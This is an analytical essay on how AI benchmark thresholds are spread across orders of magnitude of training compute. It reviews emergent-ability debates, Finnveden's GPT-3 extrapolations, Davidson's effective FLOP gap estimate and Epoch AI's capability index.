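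The theory in *EdgeBench* derives the same curve in a different way. It treats a task as a network of parts, where completing one part helps an agent complete neighbouring ones. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slows again near the end because little remains. The growth rate is proportional to x × (1 − x), where x is the completed share, so progress follows a logistic curve. According to this theory, the average across many tasks follows a single logistic curve only if their midpoints and speeds are similar. *EdgeBench* lists widely dispersed midpoints among the conditions that could break the pattern. A clean S-curve would then suggest that the tasks are alike, although *EdgeBench* measures progress against an agent's working time, not training compute.

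### What results on single items can show

Repeated attempts help distinguish fixed thresholds from gradual improvement. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark and tries every item twice. If thresholds are fixed, it solves the same 50% of items both times. If every item is equally hard and the model has an even chance on each, it solves only 25% of items on both attempts.

Repeated attempts by one model can't show whether another model trained with the same compute would solve the same items. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of copies of small models to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. At many sizes, some copies learned to handle longer numbers and the rest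 did not, with few in between. The share of successful copies rose gradually with size, although the most common result jumped.

They found something similar on MMLU. They replaced the top layer of an existing language model with random values 80 times and continued training each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, some copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, while others scored 25% or more. This split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. Copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or better. These experiments only partly retrained small models, so the results may not carry over to full training runs. If they do, the share of training runs that solve a given item rises over a range of compute, even though each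 finished model either can or can't solve it.

The ideal data would record results on every item for models at many levels of compute, with several training runs at each level. Researchers could then fit a curve with its own midpoint and slope to each item. Epoch AI estimates such slopes, but for whole benchmarks rather than single items.

Wu and Lo (2025) came closer to this than most in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They tested 56 models, trained with roughly 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP, on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Results on single questions were too noisy to use, so they sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty and plotted each group's score against the logarithm of training compute. The score was a continuous measure based on the probability a model gave to the correct option, rather than accuracy.

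On the easiest questions, performance improved, got worse and then improved steadily as compute grew. On the hardest, it got worse before it got better. These trends roughly cancelled out until about 3 × 10²² FLOP, so the overall score hardly moved. After that, performance improved on easy and hard questions together, so it didn't simply rise on one group after another. One hard question asked between which temperatures heat "doesn't flow". Small models tended to overlook the negation and prefer an answer that would have been right without it.

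Five other tasks showed similar patterns, but on ARC, HellaSwag and a test of understanding short narratives, most groups improved steadily with compute. If performance on a question can fall as well as rise with compute, the question has no single threshold, and the score curve is not a cumulative distribution of thresholds.

Two features of the design weaken the finding. Wu and Lo sorted the questions by how well the smaller models did on them, so the easiest group probably includes questions that those models got right by luck. Part of the later decline may occur because larger models didn't have the same luck on those questions. The pattern also depends on how the models were scored. Wu and Lo normally rescaled each model's probabilities for the available options to add up to 100%. Without this step, the declines disappeared on two of the three tasks they checked, arithmetic and Persian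 question answering.

The time that tasks take people is another kind of item-level evidence. Task lengths on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, look lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, though this is an informal observation rather than a published result. If the length of task that models can handle grows steadily on a logarithmic scale, scores should follow the cumulative curve of a bell-shaped distribution, which is very close to a logistic curve.

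Converting a spread in task length into a spread in compute requires knowing how the length of tasks models can handle grows with compute. If ten times as much compute let models handle tasks three times as long, or about half an OOM longer, a spread of 1 OOM in task length would correspond to about 2 OOMs of compute.

### Abrupt gains and the choice of score

Whether single items have sharp thresholds is closely related to a longer-running dispute about sudden gains in AI ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, on which models performed no better than chance until a certain scale and then improved sharply. GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, and four- and five-digit numbers at 3.1 × 10²³. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has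 the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance even at their largest sizes, but PaLM rose above chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴.

The few-shot abilities listed by Wei and colleagues (those that models show after seeing a few examples, without further training) appeared between 1.3 × 10²² and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range of 2.3 OOMs. This range is a rough estimate of how thresholds vary, because each figure is the training compute of the smallest tested model that beat chance, and neighbouring models were often an OOM apart. Wei and colleagues also warn that better training data can lower the scale at which an ability appears.

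Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method produces the sudden jumps in benchmark performance. If a model must get all five tokens of an answer right to earn any credit, its score rises from 3% to 33% to 77% as its chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%. The improvement looks abrupt even though per-token accuracy rises steadily.

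"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how performance is measured, using arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-3 family. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers turned the jumps into smooth improvement. With strict scoring but more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In a set of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, more than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, exact matching and multiple choice.

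The scoring rule also affects thresholds. Suppose a model's error rate per token is 50% at 10²¹ FLOP and halves with each OOM of compute. If errors are independent and every token must be correct, models score 90% at 10²³·³ FLOP on a benchmark with one-token answers and at 10²⁵·⁶ FLOP on one with five-token answers. The thresholds are 2.3 OOMs apart even though both benchmarks measure the same skill. Whether to treat that gap as an artefact depends on what the benchmark is for. A contract with one wrong figure may be useless, so all-or-nothing scoring can be the better guide to when AI can do paid work.

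In multiple-choice scoring, a model gets credit when the correct option becomes its most probable one, so each question has a definite switching point even if the probabilities change smoothly. The benchmark score jumps only if many questions switch at nearly the same compute. An abrupt rise in the score is therefore evidence of clustered thresholds, even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that nothing abrupt happens inside the model.

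Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at many points during training on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (a continuous measure of prediction error) all began to improve once the model's training loss fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks that show discontinuities even under continuous metrics, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, because four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as a case of emergence.

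*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported sharp transitions but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in the loss on individual examples, which an average can hide. So we can't safely assume that every item has a fixed threshold or that every item improves gradually.

### Many discrete skills and a smooth total

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of how sharp thresholds could coexist with smooth overall progress. It supposes that a model's knowledge consists of many indivisible skills, each of which it has either learned or not. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful first. If the k-th skill is used with frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), the reducible loss after n skills is proportional to n^−α, so it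 falls smoothly even though each skill is learned in a discrete step.

One experiment trained small neural networks on an artificial dataset of 500 separate puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, but different puzzles took different amounts of data or training, and the average loss fell along a smooth power law.

Real language models fit this picture less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens of text. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it dropped at several. The theory can account for this if several skills contribute to the same prediction. If they do, most items have no single threshold, and gradual improvement on an item is the sum of several small steps.

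The theory also implies a distribution of thresholds. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the share of use that depends on unlearned skills falls as N^−α, where N is the number of parameters. With the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured, each tenfold increase in model size cuts that share by only about 17%, and the thresholds have a standard deviation of about 5 OOMs of model size. With the exponent of 0.34 from Chinchilla's law, the standard deviation would be 1.3 OOMs. Both exponents give a long tail of rarely useful skills and no clusters.

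This distribution weights skills by how often they help predict text, which may have little to do with their economic value. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training.

### What different distributions would look like

The table shows the scores that three distributions of fixed thresholds would produce. In the smooth case, thresholds are spread evenly between 10²⁰ and 10²⁸ FLOP. In the clustered case, they follow a logistic distribution with a midpoint at 10²⁴ and a slope of 4. In the two-humped case, half the items cluster around 10²² and half around 10²⁶, each with a slope of 4.

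| Distribution | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 13% | 25% | 38% | 50% | 63% | 75% | 88% |
| Clustered | 0% | 0% | 2% | 50% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-humped | 1% | 25% | 49% | 50% | 51% | 75% | 99% |

When thresholds are spread smoothly, the curve is nearly a straight line. When they are clustered, it has a long flat stretch and then a steep climb. When they form two humps, it climbs, levels off and climbs again. The standard deviation alone doesn't identify the shape, since it is 2.3 orders of magnitude in the smooth case and 2.1 in the two-humped case.

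The spacing of the models matters as much as their number. The smooth and two-humped distributions both give scores of 25%, 50% and 75% at 10²², 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so they cannot be distinguished using only models at those points, 2 OOMs apart. Models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP would show the difference. But if the distribution has two humps, their scores would stay around 50%, and a fitted curve might put the ceiling there, as if the remaining items were unsolvable. If the horizontal axis is time rather than compute, scores also level off when developers increase effective compute more slowly.

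A real gap in difficulty between groups of items can be hard to see in the scores. The difficulty distribution for the pooled items of benchmarks A and B has two humps, but the score rises by about 13 points per OOM near the first hump and by 11.5 between the humps. Errors of a few points in the scores would hide this difference.

Gradual improvement on single items blurs all three shapes. If models improve on each item along a curve with a slope of 1, a benchmark's score takes 4.4 OOMs to climb from 10% to 90% even when all its items have the same threshold. A wide score curve therefore doesn't rule out clustered thresholds. A steep curve is more informative, because gradual improvement and random errors in measuring compute can only widen the curve. If a score climbs from 10% to 90% within 1 OOM of accurately measured effective compute, most of the benchmark's items must have thresholds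 that are close together.

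## The first estimate, from GPT-3's task categories

The estimate that benchmarks lie 4 to 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute apart comes from graphs that Lukas Finnveden drew. He wanted to forecast how much more compute a successor to GPT-3 would need to do nearly as well as possible on the tests in the GPT-3 paper. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) gives his forecasts for a range of task categories. Davidson later used the distances between those categories as evidence about the effective FLOP gap.

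### Eight models and eleven categories

The GPT-3 paper, by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, reported scores for eight language models of different sizes, up to GPT-3. Finnveden took the few-shot scores and sorted the benchmarks into the paper's eleven categories. These were translation, factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, text completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, SAT analogies, the SuperGLUE suite of language tests, arithmetic, unscrambling words, and judging whether a statement is consistent with a short description (ANLI).

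Finnveden had to guess some of the maximum possible scores he needed for rescaling. Where the paper gave a human score, he assumed a maximum about 5% above it. For translation, he found no good data and picked 55% on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

The first estimate gave each task category equal weight in the average. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, compared with a mean of about 4.5 per category, and it improved suddenly in the largest models, so an average over individual benchmarks rose sharply for those models. Averaging over categories removed much of that acceleration, but it gave a single analogy test as much weight as the eight SuperGLUE benchmarks.

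All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens of text, far more than the smaller ones needed. The smaller models therefore did unusually well for their size, so a graph of scores against size would have understated the gains from scaling up model size and data together. Finnveden instead plotted scores against the logarithm of each model's loss, and converted loss into compute with Kaplan's scaling laws. This works only if two models with the same loss do equally well on the tasks, even when one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little.

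The conversion was rough. OpenAI had used about six times as much compute for GPT-3 as the scaling law implied for its loss, and a second set of constants in Kaplan's paper raised the final compute estimates by a factor of two to five. Multiplying every threshold by the same number doesn't change the ratios between them, so these problems probably affect the estimate of the spread less than they affect the forecast.

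### Straight lines, S-curves and three outliers

Most categories started at similar scores, improved at similar rates and ended at similar scores, which surprised Finnveden because the tasks were so varied. He attributed this partly to a selection effect, because researchers had chosen all the tasks to be neither too easy nor too hard for the language models of the time.

ANLI, arithmetic and unscrambling did not fit the pattern. ANLI was built in three rounds, and in each round people wrote questions to fool a model trained on all the earlier ones. Even the full-sized GPT-3 had only just begun to improve on these questions. On arithmetic and unscrambling, the smaller models made no progress and the larger ones improved very fast. Finnveden suspected that these tasks were narrow enough for a model to get them right consistently once it had learned how.

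He extended the trends in eight categories with straight lines, leaving out ANLI, arithmetic and unscrambling because they were clearly not on linear trends. He also extended the trends in ten categories with S-curves, leaving out only ANLI. All eleven categories still counted towards the average.

He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic about scores above 90%, because progress would probably slow before then. He thought the S-curves were a more sensible middle guess, though if anything slightly pessimistic, since the scores still looked linear and might stay linear until 80% or 90%. He called this speculation, because too few models had passed the midpoint to show how the curves would bend.

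On these curves, near-optimal performance on the benchmarks was at least 3 OOMs of compute away, which would cost about $1 billion. Finnveden thought it more likely than not that 5 to 6 OOMs would be enough, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. He was inclined to lower that by about an OOM to allow for better software and possible shortages of data. He expected such a model to be more than good enough for customer service, routine work as a personal assistant and simple research assistance, but probably not for most human economic activity.

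So nearly all the thresholds that Davidson later compared were extrapolations. Finnveden himself doubted that models would beat many of the benchmarks within the next 100-fold increase in compute and called the important predictions "quite shaky". Later tests support forecasts of benchmark scores over at most about 2 orders of magnitude of compute, and many of these thresholds were further out than that.

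### Davidson's reading of the graphs

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson compared the compute at which Finnveden's extrapolated curves passed 90%, and then adjusted the result by judgement.

| Step | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| From the earliest category to the latest, on straight lines | about 4 OOMs |
| The same distance on S-curves | about 5 OOMs |
| After leaving out text completion | about 4 OOMs |
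| After allowing for better scaling laws | about 3 OOMs |
| After adding 2 OOMs because paid work is more varied | about 5 OOMs |

Davidson pointed out that both sets of curves omit ANLI, the task on which models did worst, so both understate the distance. He didn't mention that the straight lines also omit arithmetic and unscrambling. The figures of 4 and 5 OOMs therefore cover different tasks, so the shape of the curve is not the only reason they differ.

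Davidson removed text completion because it is very similar to what GPT models do in training. That reason is debatable, because the effective FLOP gap is supposed to reflect how unequal tasks are in difficulty for AI, and he lists some tasks' resemblance to pre-training as a cause of that inequality. Some paid work, such as drafting routine letters, is also close to predicting text. Removing the easiest category when the hardest is already missing will nearly always make the remaining categories look more alike in difficulty.

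The reduction from 4 to 3 OOMs accounts for the Chinchilla scaling law. Davidson estimated this correction without calculating it. It amounts to shrinking every distance by a quarter.

Finnveden had not calculated it either by April 2022, when a reader asked him about Chinchilla. The reader had overlaid graphs from the Chinchilla paper and concluded that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had previously taken 10²⁷. Finnveden replied that the reader had ignored an adjustment in his extrapolation, which already assumed that training data would have to grow faster than Kaplan's simplest law implied. He also found the losses in the two papers hard to compare, since Chinchilla's formula never falls below 1.69 and he had seen much lower estimates of the best possible loss.

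The last step accounts for 2 of the final 5 OOMs. Davidson reasoned that researchers had picked the benchmarks partly for being appropriately challenging, which would narrow their range of difficulty. Paid tasks aren't selected this way, and many of them involve more than language. He called the addition tentative and concluded that the GPT-3 evidence pointed to a gap of more than 3 OOMs, with a best guess of about 5.

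### Where the estimate stood among the other evidence

Davidson combined this with a comparison between game-playing systems and language models as evidence of how compute needs vary between domains. He gave this evidence, one of eight rows in his table, a weight of 4 out of 5.

| Consideration | Davidson's tentative conclusion about the gap | Weight (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | An upper limit, which is tight if the requirement is low | 5 |
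| What AI could already do | A lower limit on where the gap starts | 3 |
| Length of activity needed for training | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Differences between domains, including GPT-3's benchmarks | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5, with 8 plausible | 4 |
| Improvement within one domain | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | Best guess 3 OOMs, with 1 plausible | 2 |
| Brain size among humans | Best guess 2 to 3 OOMs, with 0.5 plausible | 3 |
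| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The gap could be no bigger than about 12 OOMs, because the largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Davidson's median guess for full automation was 10³⁶ FLOP. He also thought existing systems were far from doing 20% of cognitive work and wanted to start the gap above 10²⁷ FLOP, probably above 10²⁸.

The row on length of activity concerns how much experience a system needs to tell whether a change to its behaviour has helped. If some paid tasks need only a second but the hardest need a year, the hardest need about 30 million times as much data, which means 7.5 OOMs more compute for a model of the same size. Davidson expected the real difference to be smaller but still above 5 OOMs. He gave the row a low weight because he wasn't sure the concept was useful.

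To estimate improvement within one domain, he looked at language models as a whole. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about 2.5 OOMs of effective compute. His "extremely rough sense" was that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. That would be 5 OOMs, or about 4 with the newer scaling law. Expertise at Go suggested a much smaller number, but he considered one game too narrow and raised the combined estimate to 5 OOMs.

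The human brain estimate rests on a chain of assumptions. Davidson read studies of brain volume and IQ as suggesting that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. Making a model ten times as large takes about 24 successive 10% increases, which would add about 110 points. Training compute rises with the square of model size, so this takes 2 OOMs more compute. He judged that going from an IQ of 45 to 155 would cross the whole gap. His main objection to his own argument was that AI's abilities are uneven. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally.

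Davidson estimated that human brains have about three times the computing capacity of chimpanzee brains, with perhaps another factor of three from better "software". If the gap corresponds to the step from chimpanzee to human, it is 1 to 2 orders of magnitude. Starting from rats instead gives 4 to 6, though he found the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

Based on these considerations, his overall best guess was 4 OOMs, with 1 or 8 also plausible. The guess depends on how hard full automation is. If full automation needs only 10³⁰ effective FLOP, he would expect a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs, because the systems of 2022 were already too close to that point for a much larger one. If it needs 10³⁸ or more, he would expect 5 to 6 OOMs.

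Davidson partly relied on a weighted average of an adjusted version of the table. A plain weighted average of the five rows with usable numbers, counting "more than 5" as 5 and "2 to 3" as 2.5, is 4.2 OOMs. Dropping the row on differences between domains lowers this to just under 4, and replacing that row's best guess of 5 with 3 or 8 gives 3.6 or 5.0. So even a large error in reading Finnveden's graphs would have moved the central estimate by less than an OOM. The benchmarks were consistent with an estimate that rested mostly on other considerations, all of which were also rough guesses.

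### What a first-to-last range measures

The distance from the earliest category to the latest is a poor measure of spread because it grows with the number of categories. A longer list is more likely to contain an unusually easy task and an unusually hard one, even if the distribution of difficulty stays the same.

Neither Finnveden nor Davidson corrected for this. The correction is simple if we assume that the logarithms of the categories' compute thresholds are independent draws from one normal distribution, and that the fitted curves locate the thresholds exactly. The expected range is then a known multiple of the standard deviation.

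| Number of categories | Expected range | Range if the standard deviation is 1.5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 standard deviations | 4.3 OOMs |
| 10 | 3.1 standard deviations | 4.6 OOMs |
| 100 | 5.0 standard deviations | 7.5 OOMs |

The straight lines gave a range of 4 OOMs across eight categories, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 OOMs. The S-curves gave 5 OOMs across ten, which implies about 1.6. Someone who repeated the exercise with a hundred categories from the same distribution should expect them to span 7 to 8 OOMs, and might wrongly conclude that task difficulty varied much more than Finnveden's graphs suggested.

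Like the logistic curve, a normal distribution has no highest value, so the 99th percentile stands in for the upper end of the effective FLOP gap. It lies 3.17 standard deviations above the 20th percentile, a distance of about 4.4 OOMs for the straight lines and 5.1 for the S-curves. These are close to the raw ranges of 4 and 5 only because a list of eight to ten categories happens to have a range of about three standard deviations. Using the 99.9th percentile instead gives 5.5 to 6.3 OOMs.

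The middle of the distribution matters less than its tail. If the thresholds were spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value, the same ranges would put the 20th and 99th percentiles 4.1 to 4.8 OOMs apart, almost the same as with the bell curve. But no task would then lie beyond the highest value, whereas a distribution with a heavier tail than the bell curve could put the last few tasks many OOMs further away. Ten categories are too few to distinguish these cases.

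Ten categories also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Even if every assumption holds, a range of 5 OOMs is consistent, at 90% confidence, with a standard deviation anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.7 OOMs. The distance from the 20th to the 99th percentile could then be anywhere from 3.5 to 8.5 OOMs. That covers most of the range Davidson considered plausible, even before accounting for doubts about whether benchmarks resemble paid work.

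Some of the assumptions probably make the spread look too small. ANLI is missing because it was the hardest. If it was the hardest of eleven draws and the other ten span 5 OOMs, the implied standard deviation rises from 1.6 to about 1.9 OOMs, and the distance between the 20th and 99th percentiles rises to 6 OOMs. Averaging within categories also hides differences, since a category of four benchmarks can reach 90% when models score 100% on three and 60% on the fourth.

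Errors in the fitted curves have the opposite effect, because they spread out the thresholds even when the tasks are equally hard. If the extrapolated thresholds are typically off by 1 OOM, which is modest for forecasts this far ahead, the true standard deviations are only about 1.0 and 1.2, and the distance between the percentiles falls to between 3 and 4 OOMs.

All of these figures use Kaplan's scaling laws. Reducing them by a quarter, as Davidson did, turns 4.4 to 5.1 OOMs into 3.3 to 3.8. This is slightly more than the 3 OOMs he reached by dropping text completion, and it doesn't require deciding which categories to leave out. It is still based on tasks that researchers had selected for their difficulty, so there is still a reason to increase it.

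### How the curves fared with PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Finnveden (2023) collected the original post and two updates under the same title. In each update he added newer models to the graphs. This was an informal version of Epoch AI's test, in which they hid the largest models' scores and predicted them from the rest.

*PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) compared the S-curves fitted to GPT-3's results alone with the results of Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained on 780 billion tokens. Google hadn't reported a comparable loss, so Finnveden inferred PaLM's position on the axis from its size and training data.

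PaLM's average across the categories was on trend. It was also on trend for common sense and reading comprehension, but below trend for text completion, pronouns and factual questions, and above trend for SuperGLUE. PaLM made large gains on ANLI, which was not too surprising for a category at the bottom of an S-curve. Finnveden put little stock in the average because the relative weights of the categories were arbitrary. He also noted that PaLM's developers claimed to have improved their methods since GPT-3, so a score on the old trend was arguably a little disappointing.

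An accurate average doesn't confirm the spread, since categories above and below trend can cancel out. The errors in individual categories are more informative. Text completion, which Davidson had singled out as close to the training task, did worse than predicted, so a new fit would tend to raise its threshold and bring it closer to those of the harder categories. Performance on SuperGLUE was so high that it landed on the line predicted for text completion. The order of the categories, as well as the distances between them, was therefore uncertain even for the next large model.

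By then, Finnveden also doubted the choice of S-curves, saying it "was never that well-motivated". He wrote that newer and harder benchmarks such as MMLU and BIG-Bench would be more useful, because benchmarks that models have almost solved provide limited information.

In 2023 he added two more models and redrew the graphs using the Chinchilla scaling law. For Google's PaLM-2, he relied on a leak reported by CNBC that it had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. He put its effective size between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its average score was slightly above the trend at the lower figure and slightly below it at the higher one, and individual categories deviated much as they had for PaLM. Its compute was uncertain by more than half an OOM, so its results could not be used to detect a smaller error in the trend.

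For OpenAI's GPT-4, Finnveden used an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI had published results for only four of the more than twenty benchmarks in his data. GPT-4 beat the forecast on ARC, which consists of grade-school science questions from the Allen Institute for AI. It fell short on WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. It matched the forecast on HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense. The average of the four was on trend, though Finnveden would have expected better after two and a half years of algorithmic improvements. All four benchmarks were close to saturation, so scores had little room to depart from the forecast curve.

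When a reader asked how far off very high scores were, Finnveden looked at the curves fitted to GPT-3 and PaLM and answered that 90% was about 1 OOM away and 95% about 3. Raising the target by five points therefore added about 2 OOMs, two thirds of the 3 OOMs that Davidson took as the gap between GPT-3's task categories after allowing for better scaling laws.

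## Placing many benchmarks on one difficulty scale

Finnveden's graphs lacked enough data because developers test each new model on a different selection of benchmarks. Comparing many benchmarks over several years requires a method that can link models that were tested on different ones.

### One number for each model, two for each benchmark

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a method at Epoch AI, with funding from Google DeepMind. They assume that a single number, C, describes how capable a model is. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which reflects how widely its problems vary in difficulty. The expected score is:

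score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

This is the logistic curve again, with a model's hidden capability on the horizontal axis instead of the logarithm of compute. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The fit does not use compute or release dates.

The method can link tests even when no single model has taken all of them. Suppose three tests all have a slope of 1. Model P scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the medium one, and model Q scores 88% on the medium test and 50% on the hard one. A score of 88% means that C is 2 units above D, and a score of 50% means that they are equal. The medium test is therefore 2 units harder than the easy one, and the hard test is 2 units harder than the medium one. This puts the easy and hard tests 4 units apart, although neither model took both. Errors in the scores on the medium test carry over into that distance.

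Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores, or about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 1 to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve every slope. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the pronoun test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

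A single number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. It leaves out some strengths and weaknesses on particular kinds of task. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

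The shape of the curve is less certain. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-curve.

### The distance from the easiest to the hardest

On this scale, WinoGrande is at 0, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a capability of 2.65. The hardest benchmarks are substantially above GPT-5, so they are more than 2.65 units harder than WinoGrande.

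Both ends of that range are doubtful. WinoGrande offers two answers to each question, so random guessing scores 50%. In a fit to raw scores, a difficulty of 0 would correspond to a model that had learned nothing, well below the level at which models solve half of the solvable questions. At the other end, Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models had done well on them, so most scores lay on the flat lower part of the curve.

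### From units of difficulty to orders of magnitude

Turning these units into compute requires a second formula, which relates a model's capability to its training FLOP:

C = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. A tenfold increase in compute raises C by 2.3 × k, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. So the distance between two benchmarks is:

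distance in OOMs = difference in D ÷ (2.3 × k)

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that share the same training recipe. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The estimates were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, averaging 0.168. They trusted the LLaMA 3.1 estimate less but had no strong reason to drop it.

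| Value of k | OOMs per unit of D | GPT-4 to GPT-5 (1.05 units) | WinoGrande to GPT-5's level (2.65 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 3.6 | 3.8 OOMs | 9.6 OOMs |
| 0.168 (average) | 2.6 | 2.7 OOMs | 6.9 OOMs |
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 2.2 | 2.3 OOMs | 5.8 OOMs |

The same distance in difficulty can thus equal under 6 OOMs of compute or nearly 10, depending on which family of four models is used for the conversion. Fitting one line through all models with known compute gives a k of 0.22, which is too high for this purpose because the fit counts some of the gains from algorithms as gains from compute.

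The range of 6.9 OOMs is much wider than the 4 to 5 OOMs in Finnveden's graphs, but it comes from 38 benchmarks instead of eight to ten, and larger samples tend to have wider ranges. The expected range of 38 draws from a normal distribution is about 4.3 standard deviations. If WinoGrande and GPT-5's level marked the two ends, the standard deviation would be 1.6 OOMs, against 1.4 to 1.6 for Finnveden's categories. The values of k in the table are consistent with standard deviations from 1.3 to 2.2 OOMs. The agreement with Finnveden's figures is partly luck, since the true top of the range is higher and the bottom is poorly defined.

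The same formula gives a rate of algorithmic progress. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by k and taking the exponential shows that the compute needed to reach the same capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year. Allowing for the uncertainty in k and in the trend, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1 to 50. They also looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. This gave factors of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but they consider this estimate less reliable.

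The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, which at the average k equals a 26-fold (1.4 OOM) yearly increase in effective compute. Algorithms contributed a factor of 6 and larger training runs a factor of about 4.5. The yearly increase would be 16-fold if k were 0.20 and almost 100-fold if k were 0.12.

These figures also help convert between task length and compute. Ho and colleagues found that the length of tasks a model can handle, as METR measures it, grows roughly in proportion to exp(3.69 × C). At the average k, ten times as much effective compute lets models handle tasks about four times as long. A spread of 1 OOM in task length would then correspond to about 1.6 OOMs of compute.

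### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes an updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* keeps the same S-curve but estimates a range of plausible values for each number. The index includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. The scale is again arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

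Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the earlier scale, so one OOM of effective compute corresponds to roughly 9 ECI points, or between 6.6 and 11 with the other values of k.

Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can saturate at points far apart on the scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, both have a difficulty of 145.4 points. (ARC-AGI is unrelated to the school science questions called ARC.) Models need about 35 points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. At 9 points per OOM, those climbs take 3.9 and 1.4 OOMs. The same slopes put WeirdML's 90% threshold about 17 points, or 1.9 OOMs, above ARC-AGI's.

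Three mathematics benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lie much further apart. Models reach 50% at about 110 points on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and at about 138 on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, a difference of about 3 OOMs. GPT-5, at about 150 points, scored only 25% to 27% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The 50% point for those tiers must therefore be above 150, more than 4 OOMs above GSM8K's. Epoch AI chose these three benchmarks because they differ considerably in difficulty, so the distances between them are weak evidence about a typical pair.

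In the same data, models with nearly the same ECI can score very differently on a single benchmark. A preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning both have an ECI of about 138.6. On OTIS Mock AIME, the Gemini model scored 73% and the Claude model 40%.

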